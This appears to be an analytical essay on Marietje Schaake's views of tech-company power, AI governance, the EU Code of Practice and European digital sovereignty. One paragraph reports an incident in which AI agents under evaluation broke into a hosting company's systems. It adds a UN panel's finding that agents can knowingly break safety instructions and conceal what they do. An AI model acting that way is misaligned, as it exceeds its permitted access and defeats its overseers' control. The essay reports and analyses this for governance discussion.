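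The panel released a preliminary report a few days before that meeting. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), it covers seven fields, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. The panel found that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has long warned of catastrophic risks, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The panel was much more alarmed than the advisory body had been in 2024. One of its reasons, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), is that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle is doubling every four to seven months.

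Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train the systems. He argued that governments everywhere use the UN's assessment as a reference point, so if it hides human responsibility, the policies based on it will too. Schaake might well have made this criticism. But it concerns who should answer for a failure, and Bengio's warning about how bad the failure might be could be right whatever definition the panel uses.

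On 21 September 2026 the panel published its first thematic brief, about an incident that summer in which OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the findings. Bengio said researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had the wrong goal, was able to pursue it and faced no barrier in its surroundings. He said all three conditions had now come together “in a real system, not a laboratory”. The panel saw the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

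The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring. It suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. That brings the world closer to the first development on the advisory body's list, the prospect of systems that nobody can control. The OpenAI agents do not quite meet that description, because people stopped them.

### Drafting the Code of Practice

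The UN can only advise on these risks, but the EU's AI Act already obliges makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that such models could cause. The Act does not specify how they should do this, so the Code of Practice provides the details.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, appointed independent experts to chair four working groups. Schaake chaired the group on companies' internal risk management and governance, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. The chairs and vice-chairs published a first draft on 14 November 2024 (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024), and two more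 drafts followed. The final version was due in April 2025 and appeared on 10 July.

When it published the third draft, the European Commission said that about 1,000 stakeholders had taken part, including representatives of the member states. The chairs received 354 written comments on the first draft alone. According to the Commission, model makers also had their own workshops, and all participants could read the minutes. Schaake thus helped run a process that heard the companies separately but left the drafting to the independent chairs, which is close to the division of labour she had recommended.

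### What the safety and security chapter requires

The Code has three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright are for all makers of general-purpose models, and the third, on safety and security, is only for those whose models carry systemic risk. The AI Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A company that signs the third chapter agrees to write a safety framework, show it to the AI Office and follow it through these steps:

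1. **Identifying risks.** The company must always examine four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others that its model might pose, and describe how each could lead to harm.
2. **Assessing them.** It tests the model, gathers outside evidence and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Independent evaluators must normally take part, with exceptions, for instance when the company cannot find qualified ones. Monitoring goes on after release.
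3. **Setting acceptable levels.** The company defines in advance, mostly in terms of what the model can do, how much risk it will accept, and adds a safety margin. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards, or else hold back, restrict or withdraw the model. It sends the AI Office a report with its reasoning before release.
4. **Assigning responsibility.** Particular people must own each risk, others must check their work, and a board committee or similar body must oversee them. Staff who raise concerns must not suffer retaliation.
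5. **Reporting serious incidents.** A first report is due within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days after a serious cybersecurity breach, ten after a death and 15 after other serious harm.

The drafters use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They list possible causes such as deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. The UN panel used almost the same definition in 2026.

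The third step is the least strict because each company chooses its own limits. Two companies could reach different decisions about equally dangerous models, and a company in a hurry has a reason to set its limits high. Defenders can answer that nobody yet knows where a common limit for loss of control should lie, and that a regulator who can read a company's reasoning can also challenge it. Schaake had complained in 2023 that companies were deciding such matters without oversight. Under the Code, companies still decide first, but they have to justify their decisions to a public authority.

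### Signatories and enforcement

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral were among the first to sign the Code, in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

Meta must still comply with the law after refusing to sign the Code. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*, and a company that has not signed has to show in some other way that it meets them. Signing makes compliance easier to prove but does not give a company immunity.

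The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later, on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. It can also fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaches of the AI Act, because the Code is voluntary. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

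### Her share in the text

The Code does not show that Schaake had come to share Bengio's fears, because the drafters did not choose the subject freely. The preamble of the AI Act, which Parliament and the member states had settled before she became a chair, already mentions problems of control and of alignment with human intentions. A code that ignored them would have left out part of what the law called for. Another working group was also chiefly responsible for the risks to be assessed.

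The fourth and fifth steps fall closer to her own group's remit. They closely resemble what she had asked for since 2019, which was that named people answer for decisions and that regulators get the facts whether or not a company wants to share them. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can support both steps, because they also help when a model assists a hacker or manipulates voters. Her willingness to lead the work shows that she thought companies should have to test for loss of control, but not how probable she thinks it is. Her later call in the Farsight interview for rules on “breakaway AI systems” is better evidence of her own position, because she was speaking only for herself.

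## 2024 to 2026: The Tech Coup, De machtscode and their critics

*The Tech Coup*, which Princeton University Press published in September 2024, is Schaake's own work, unlike the UN report and the Code of Practice. She expands on her 2019 Bloomberg article and uses "coup" to mean a gradual transfer of governing functions from democratic states to companies. In *Resisting the Tech Coup*, an interview with Hendrix (2024), she stressed that she meant "an ecosystem of tech companies, bigger ones, smaller ones", including spyware and microchip makers that most people have never heard of.

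### How companies acquire public power

Schaake starts with powers that used to belong only to states. She gave several examples in a Stanford HAI interview about the book, *The Tech Coup* (2024). NSO Group sells Pegasus, which in her account lets any buyer with enough money hack phones as an intelligence service would. Security companies attack hackers in other countries on behalf of their clients. Elon Musk could decide who in Ukraine had access to his satellite internet service, Starlink, during the war.

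She thinks governments allowed this to happen. According to Kolbe-Guyot's *Book Review*, a chapter-by-chapter account for the Swiss research centre C4DT, Schaake traces it to the mid-1990s, when American presidents of both parties began letting the internet industry regulate itself. Companies then built the cables, data centres and chips on which governments now depend. They also invoked intellectual property to keep the workings of their products secret. As agencies outsourced more of their work, their own staff understood less of it. Schaake told Hendrix that this produces a downward spiral, because companies can then present their next product as the answer to the government's ignorance.

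Lobbying is another part of her explanation. In a passage quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Tech Coup*, she writes that 75% of the lobbyists Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google hired in 2019 came from congressional offices, other government jobs or political campaigns. She also includes the money companies give to universities and think tanks, because it affects how people think about technology before anyone drafts a law.

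Schaake is concerned with who makes decisions and whether voters can hold them to account, more than with market power. NSO Group and Clearview, which sells facial recognition software, are small companies, and splitting up Google would not affect either of them. She told Hendrix that competition law and liability rules are only an "indirect pathway" to protecting democracy, and that even the EU's recent laws hardly address the question of power directly.

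Reviewers disagree about whether she wants to break up the largest companies. Adeusi, in *Unelected Digital Sovereigns?*, lists breakups among her solutions. Futurepolis' *A complete(-ish) guide to keeping Big Tech in check*, based on an interview with her, reports that she would not oppose them but does not recommend them. The second account fits better with what she told Hendrix, and Kolbe-Guyot's long list of her remedies does not include breakups.

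### The Dutch data centres

One of Schaake's cases comes from the Netherlands, where several municipalities had to decide whether to allow a hyperscale data centre, the very large kind that the biggest technology companies build. Part-time councillors had to make the decision, and she told Stanford HAI that they faced billion-dollar companies with their lawyers, accountants, consultants and public relations firms.

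Companies often bid for such projects under another name, so a council may not know it is dealing with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Their consultants describe the economic benefits for the area in detail, but no standard obliges them to say how much energy and water the data centre will use, so councillors have to decide without knowing this. Their decisions also affect people outside the municipality, because Dutch power grids are close to their limits and data centres approved years ago have yet to be connected.

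Schaake wants companies to disclose who is behind a bid and to report energy use in a standard way. She concedes that this would allow a fairer debate about whether society wants more data centres but would not settle the question.

The case shows how secrecy weakens a democratic decision, but "coup" is a strong word for it, because the councillors could still have voted no. The word fits Starlink better, where a private owner could affect a military operation without a vote by any public body.

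### Her remedies

Kolbe-Guyot notes that Schaake herself doubts whether all her proposals are feasible. The main ones would work like this:

1. A "public accountability extension" would apply the transparency and accountability laws that bind a government body to any company doing that body's work. Police who may not hack a suspect's phone could no longer hire a company to do it for them. A contractor could not frustrate a journalist's request for public records by keeping them badly or calling them a trade secret.
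2. Parliaments would set up their own hubs of independent technology experts, comparable to the legal services many of them already have. The experts would advise on all kinds of legislation, from health to transport, so that members depend less on lobbyists.
3. Companies would have to report, in confidence, products they plan to sell without enough research behind them. An independent board would decide whether the precautionary principle applies, which would keep a product off the market while its possible harms remain unclear. Academic researchers would have access to it for their own tests.
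4. Governments would ban the import and export of commercial spyware, outlaw the trade in personal data by brokers, and allow only licensed organisations to issue cryptocurrencies.
5. Public authorities would measure how much they depend on commercial technology and set stricter conditions when they buy it. They would also develop a "public stack", a set of basic digital services run in the public interest.

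She also prefers laws based on general principles, such as non-discrimination, to laws written for one technology. She told Hendrix that detailed rules are out of date by the time they take effect. According to Kolbe-Guyot, in the book she criticises the EU's approach to AI on this ground and for failing to curb the influence of the wealthy companies that develop AI. This is harsher than her 2021 brief on the draft AI Act, in which she left most of the criticism to others.

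### AI and extinction in the book

AI appears throughout *The Tech Coup*, but mainly as one technology among several. The Dutch edition, *De tech coup* (Atlas Contact, 2025), has eight chapters, on subjects such as infrastructure, weapons, the public interest and sovereignty. None has AI or existential risk in its title, and Kolbe-Guyot's summary of all eight does not mention any human extinction scenario. Schaake's AI examples concern people whom a system misjudges. She recounts how Meta's chatbot BlenderBot called her a terrorist, and asks what such a mistake could mean for a member of a religious minority in an unfree country.

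Hendrix reminded Schaake of a passage late in the book, where she writes that citizens will pay if the people building AI turn out to be wrong. She agreed, and mentioned workers who lose their jobs and need retraining at public expense. She did not raise the possibility of harm too large for anyone to pay for.

Her third remedy, the precautionary principle, nevertheless applies to that possibility. She told Stanford HAI that it is useful when engineers “are themselves surprised by the behavior of AI models”. The principle is part of EU law, but the authorities have not invoked it for AI, partly because they are so eager to see AI used. When experts disagree about a danger, the principle makes their disagreement a reason to wait, whether or not anyone can say how likely a catastrophe is. In 2023 Schaake had instead responded to such disagreement by focusing on the companies' power.

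The proposal is also stricter than the Code of Practice, under which each company sets its own limit for acceptable risk. A board that insisted on scientific agreement about loss of control could keep the most capable models off the market for years. The board would not necessarily prevent an accident during development, however, because the principle as she describes it applies before a product is widely deployed. AI safety researchers also worry about what a model might do inside the company training it.

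### After Trump's return

The book describes companies weakening the state. In January 2025 the heads of several of those companies attended Donald Trump's inauguration, and Musk then led a government efficiency drive known as DOGE. In *Q&A with Marietje Schaake on the Tech Coup and Trump*, Schaake told Rosen that events in the United States “may be going beyond a coup”. She said Musk was taking over state institutions without a democratic mandate and with the president's full support.

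She made a related point in the Farsight interview, that the companies “are using state power to also dismantle the state”. This changes her thesis somewhat. In the book, companies gain power because governments are absent or ignorant, but now an elected president was helping them. In her June 2025 introduction to the Dutch edition, she admitted that the alliance between Silicon Valley and the White House went further than she could have imagined when she wrote the book.

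That introduction also addresses an objection to the title. Schaake writes that a critical journalist asked her in 2024 whether "coup" was exaggerated, but that after half a year of Trump's second term, people regularly asked her whether the word was strong enough. Kolbe-Guyot first thought that executives seeking the president's favour looked more like courtiers than plotters, but changed her mind when she saw how much access Musk had obtained. DOGE supports the word in Musk's case. Whether it does so for the other executives is less clear, since they donated money and changed their policies to please a president who had threatened to put one of them, Mark Zuckerberg, in prison.

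Rosen also asked about a warning from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had wondered whether AI would strengthen democracy or autocracy. Schaake called AI “a potent instrument for the abuse of power” and hoped the warning meant that company heads would work harder to prevent such abuse. She was much more receptive to this warning than to the 2023 extinction statement, perhaps because Amodei's concerned the danger she had long considered most important.

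### From company power to American power

With Washington on the companies' side, Schaake turned to Europe. She set out the problem in Schaake (2025), *Positie Paper Deskundigenbijeenkomst Big Tech en de Weerbaarheid van de Democratische Rechtsstaat*, a paper for an expert meeting of the Dutch Senate that May. The Netherlands got almost all its digital technology, from cloud computing to dating apps, from American companies, and the United States was ceasing to be a dependable ally. She warned that Washington could use this dependence to apply pressure, and even as a weapon.

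Schaake had already devoted a chapter of *The Tech Coup* to how governments try to regain sovereignty. The main issue in the book was that private companies make public decisions, but by 2025 it also mattered to her that the companies were American.

Her answer is digital sovereignty, the ability of a state or region to run and govern its essential technology without depending on foreign companies or governments. In the Senate paper she backs the "Eurostack", a plan for Europe to develop its own technology companies and digital services. Some people say it is too late, but she replies that nobody can conclude that something has failed before it has been seriously tried, and that believing it is too late is itself a large obstacle.

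She told Farsight that sovereignty would have a price, but that Europe has the talent. Much of that talent leaves for the United States, she said, because the capital is there. She was encouraged by DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models performed comparably to American ones with fewer resources. She expected private companies to still develop most of the technology. “I’m a liberal myself,” she said, but the market had “overreached”.

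Using a European supplier would remove the risk that the US government cuts off a service. It would not solve the problem in the Dutch data centre case, because European companies can hide their energy use and trade secrets just as easily. Europe would therefore need Schaake's accountability rules even if it bought no American technology.

### De machtscode and Mythos

Schaake returned to AI in *De machtscode* ("The power code"), a 144-page pamphlet published on 17 April 2026. Its subtitle translates as "How the invisible conflict of interests behind AI threatens our democracy". According to the publisher's description in Hoeksteen Boekhandel's *De machtscode*, people have never adopted a new technology so quickly or invested in one on such a scale. Schools, armies and governments all use AI, and with each step society hands over more democratic control. Schaake asks who receives that control,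 and argues that Europe and the Netherlands need a political response.

*De machtscode* applies the thesis of *The Tech Coup* to a single technology, AI. An event notice by Brandenburg - van de Ven (2026), *De machtscode*, summarises the argument: each new use of AI gives more power to a few companies that already have great political and geopolitical influence. Schaake now gave AI more importance than she had in 2024, when she told Hendrix that the excitement about it sometimes reminded her of blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, which people had once expected to revolutionise everything and now hardly discussed.

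When the pamphlet appeared, Schaake had a new example in Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. A news report that the blog O Voo do Corvo (2026) reposted on 14 April said that no global mechanism existed to scrutinise what Anthropic and its competitors did with risky technology. It quoted Schaake, who found it "concerning" that a private company was in charge of models with such far-reaching effects.

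Anthropic's decision looks like the restraint that Schaake had in 2023 accused company heads of lacking. Judging by her remark, it did not satisfy her because a company free to withhold a dangerous model is also free to release one. In April 2026 the European Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's duties for such models. Her point holds whether Anthropic's judgement was good or bad. But in that remark she again addressed who decides, not how much damage a model like Mythos could do.

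Her other statements that year have the same emphasis. According to the summary of a 1 May podcast (Klonick, Frazier and Schaake (2026), *Scaling Laws*), she thinks a "rule of code" is replacing the rule of law. In November the Spanish newspaper Público published an interview with her under a headline taken from her words, "AI puts democracies as we know them at risk" (Ortega (2026), *La IA pone en riesgo las democracias tal y como las conocemos*). Willemse had published her conversation with Maarten van Rossem under almost the same headline in December 2023. She had not developed her remark to Farsight about "breakaway AI systems" into a separate theme.

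### The American restriction of June 2026

Two events in the spring and summer of 2026 tested her warning about dependence. At the end of May, *Mythos highlights the need for European cooperation on AI* (2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, noted that Anthropic was sharing Mythos only with major American technology companies. European software makers could not use it to find flaws in their own products. In June the United States restricted European access to Anthropic's models. One reaction was a Euronews opinion piece titled *America can switch off the world's AI. Europe must adapt* (2026).

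The first event fits *The Tech Coup*, because a private company decided who could use its model to protect themselves. The second fits the Senate paper better, because a company that supposedly rivals states in power had to follow an order from the American government. The restriction confirmed Schaake's warning of a year earlier that Europe's suppliers were a point of weakness, but it counted against the simpler idea that companies have displaced the state.

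It does not prove that Washington meant to put pressure on Europe, since a government may also have security reasons for restricting a model that is good at finding ways into other people's systems. Whatever the motive, the effect on a European hospital or bank that relies on the model is much the same.

Schaake's remedy held up less well than her warning. Ginis, Algaba and Verbeken, three professors in Brussels, wrote that Europeans had no prospect of a home-grown Mythos, because the gap could not be closed quickly and training such a model would be very expensive. Schaake never promised quick results, so this does not refute her. The public stack she described to Farsight would cover services such as payments and health care, which Europe can build without matching the best American models. It would keep those services running after an American order, but it would not give European companies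 a tool as good as Mythos.

DeepSeek, Schaake's reason for optimism in 2025, offers Europe a way to depend less on the United States. Anyone can download its models and run them on European machines, where the US government cannot switch them off. But Europe would then depend on a Chinese company for the next version, and it would still need foreign chips.

People who fear a catastrophe have another reason to hesitate about Europe building a model as capable as Mythos. It would add another developer to the race to the frontier and another set of dangerous capabilities to secure. Schaake's precautionary board could slow that developer down, but if Europe had just lost access to American models, it would be under pressure not to let the board do so.

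### What critics object to

The June order bears on an objection Kolbe-Guyot had already made to the book. She thinks Schaake draws too simple a contrast between China, which directs its technology companies, and the United States, where technology companies have captured the government. The American government also uses those companies for control at home and influence abroad. On this view, state and industry are entangled, and it is misleading to say that one is replacing the other.

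Schaake acknowledges that governments also gain from technology companies' power. The Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes her as writing that lawmakers "want to use these technologies too, to spy on their citizens". She told Stanford HAI that governments "essentially hide behind companies" to avoid accountability, which her public accountability extension is meant to stop. The Tech Coup therefore includes cases of collusion, and since 2025 her writing on the United States has been almost entirely about it. But "coup" is still a poor name for an arrangement that benefits both sides.

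Kolbe-Guyot also finds it hard to tell when Schaake is criticising a technology as undemocratic in itself and when she is criticising the conduct of the company that sells it. The difference affects the remedy, because a ban makes sense if spyware itself is the problem, but stricter supervision might be enough if the problem is an unaccountable seller.

The reviewer in the Stanford Social Innovation Review notes that many of the cases are well known, including that of Cambridge Analytica, which collected the data of millions of Facebook users for political campaigns. Schaake writes that she does not want to "rehash stories", but the reviewer says she spends several chapters doing so. Kolbe-Guyot, by contrast, values the book for showing that the scandals form a system. Readers who have followed the subject will learn more from the cases about infrastructure and public contracts than from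 those about social media.

The same two reviewers disagree about the remedies. Kolbe-Guyot considers them among the most detailed she has read. The Stanford Social Innovation Review's reviewer likes several of them but says Schaake offers little advice on how to win political support, especially in a country where many voters distrust regulation. Schaake told Stanford HAI that citizens should keep raising their concerns, particularly with American states, which can pass laws when Congress does not. She told Farsight that Europe could use its buying power. The second suggestion is more practical, because a ministry can change contract terms without waiting for a new law.

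Another worry is that her remedies would strengthen governments that may abuse their power. A ban on spyware and the accountability extension would do the opposite, since they restrict the state as much as its suppliers, but the public stack is more open to this objection. A government that runs the systems for payments, health care and administration has a great deal of information about its citizens, and DOGE showed how quickly an administration can give people without a mandate access to such data. Schaake told Farsight that the far right was among the biggest parties in some EU countries, including her own, but she raised this as a threat to European unity in dealing with Washington. The far right's strength is also a reason to put legal limits on a public stack before building it.
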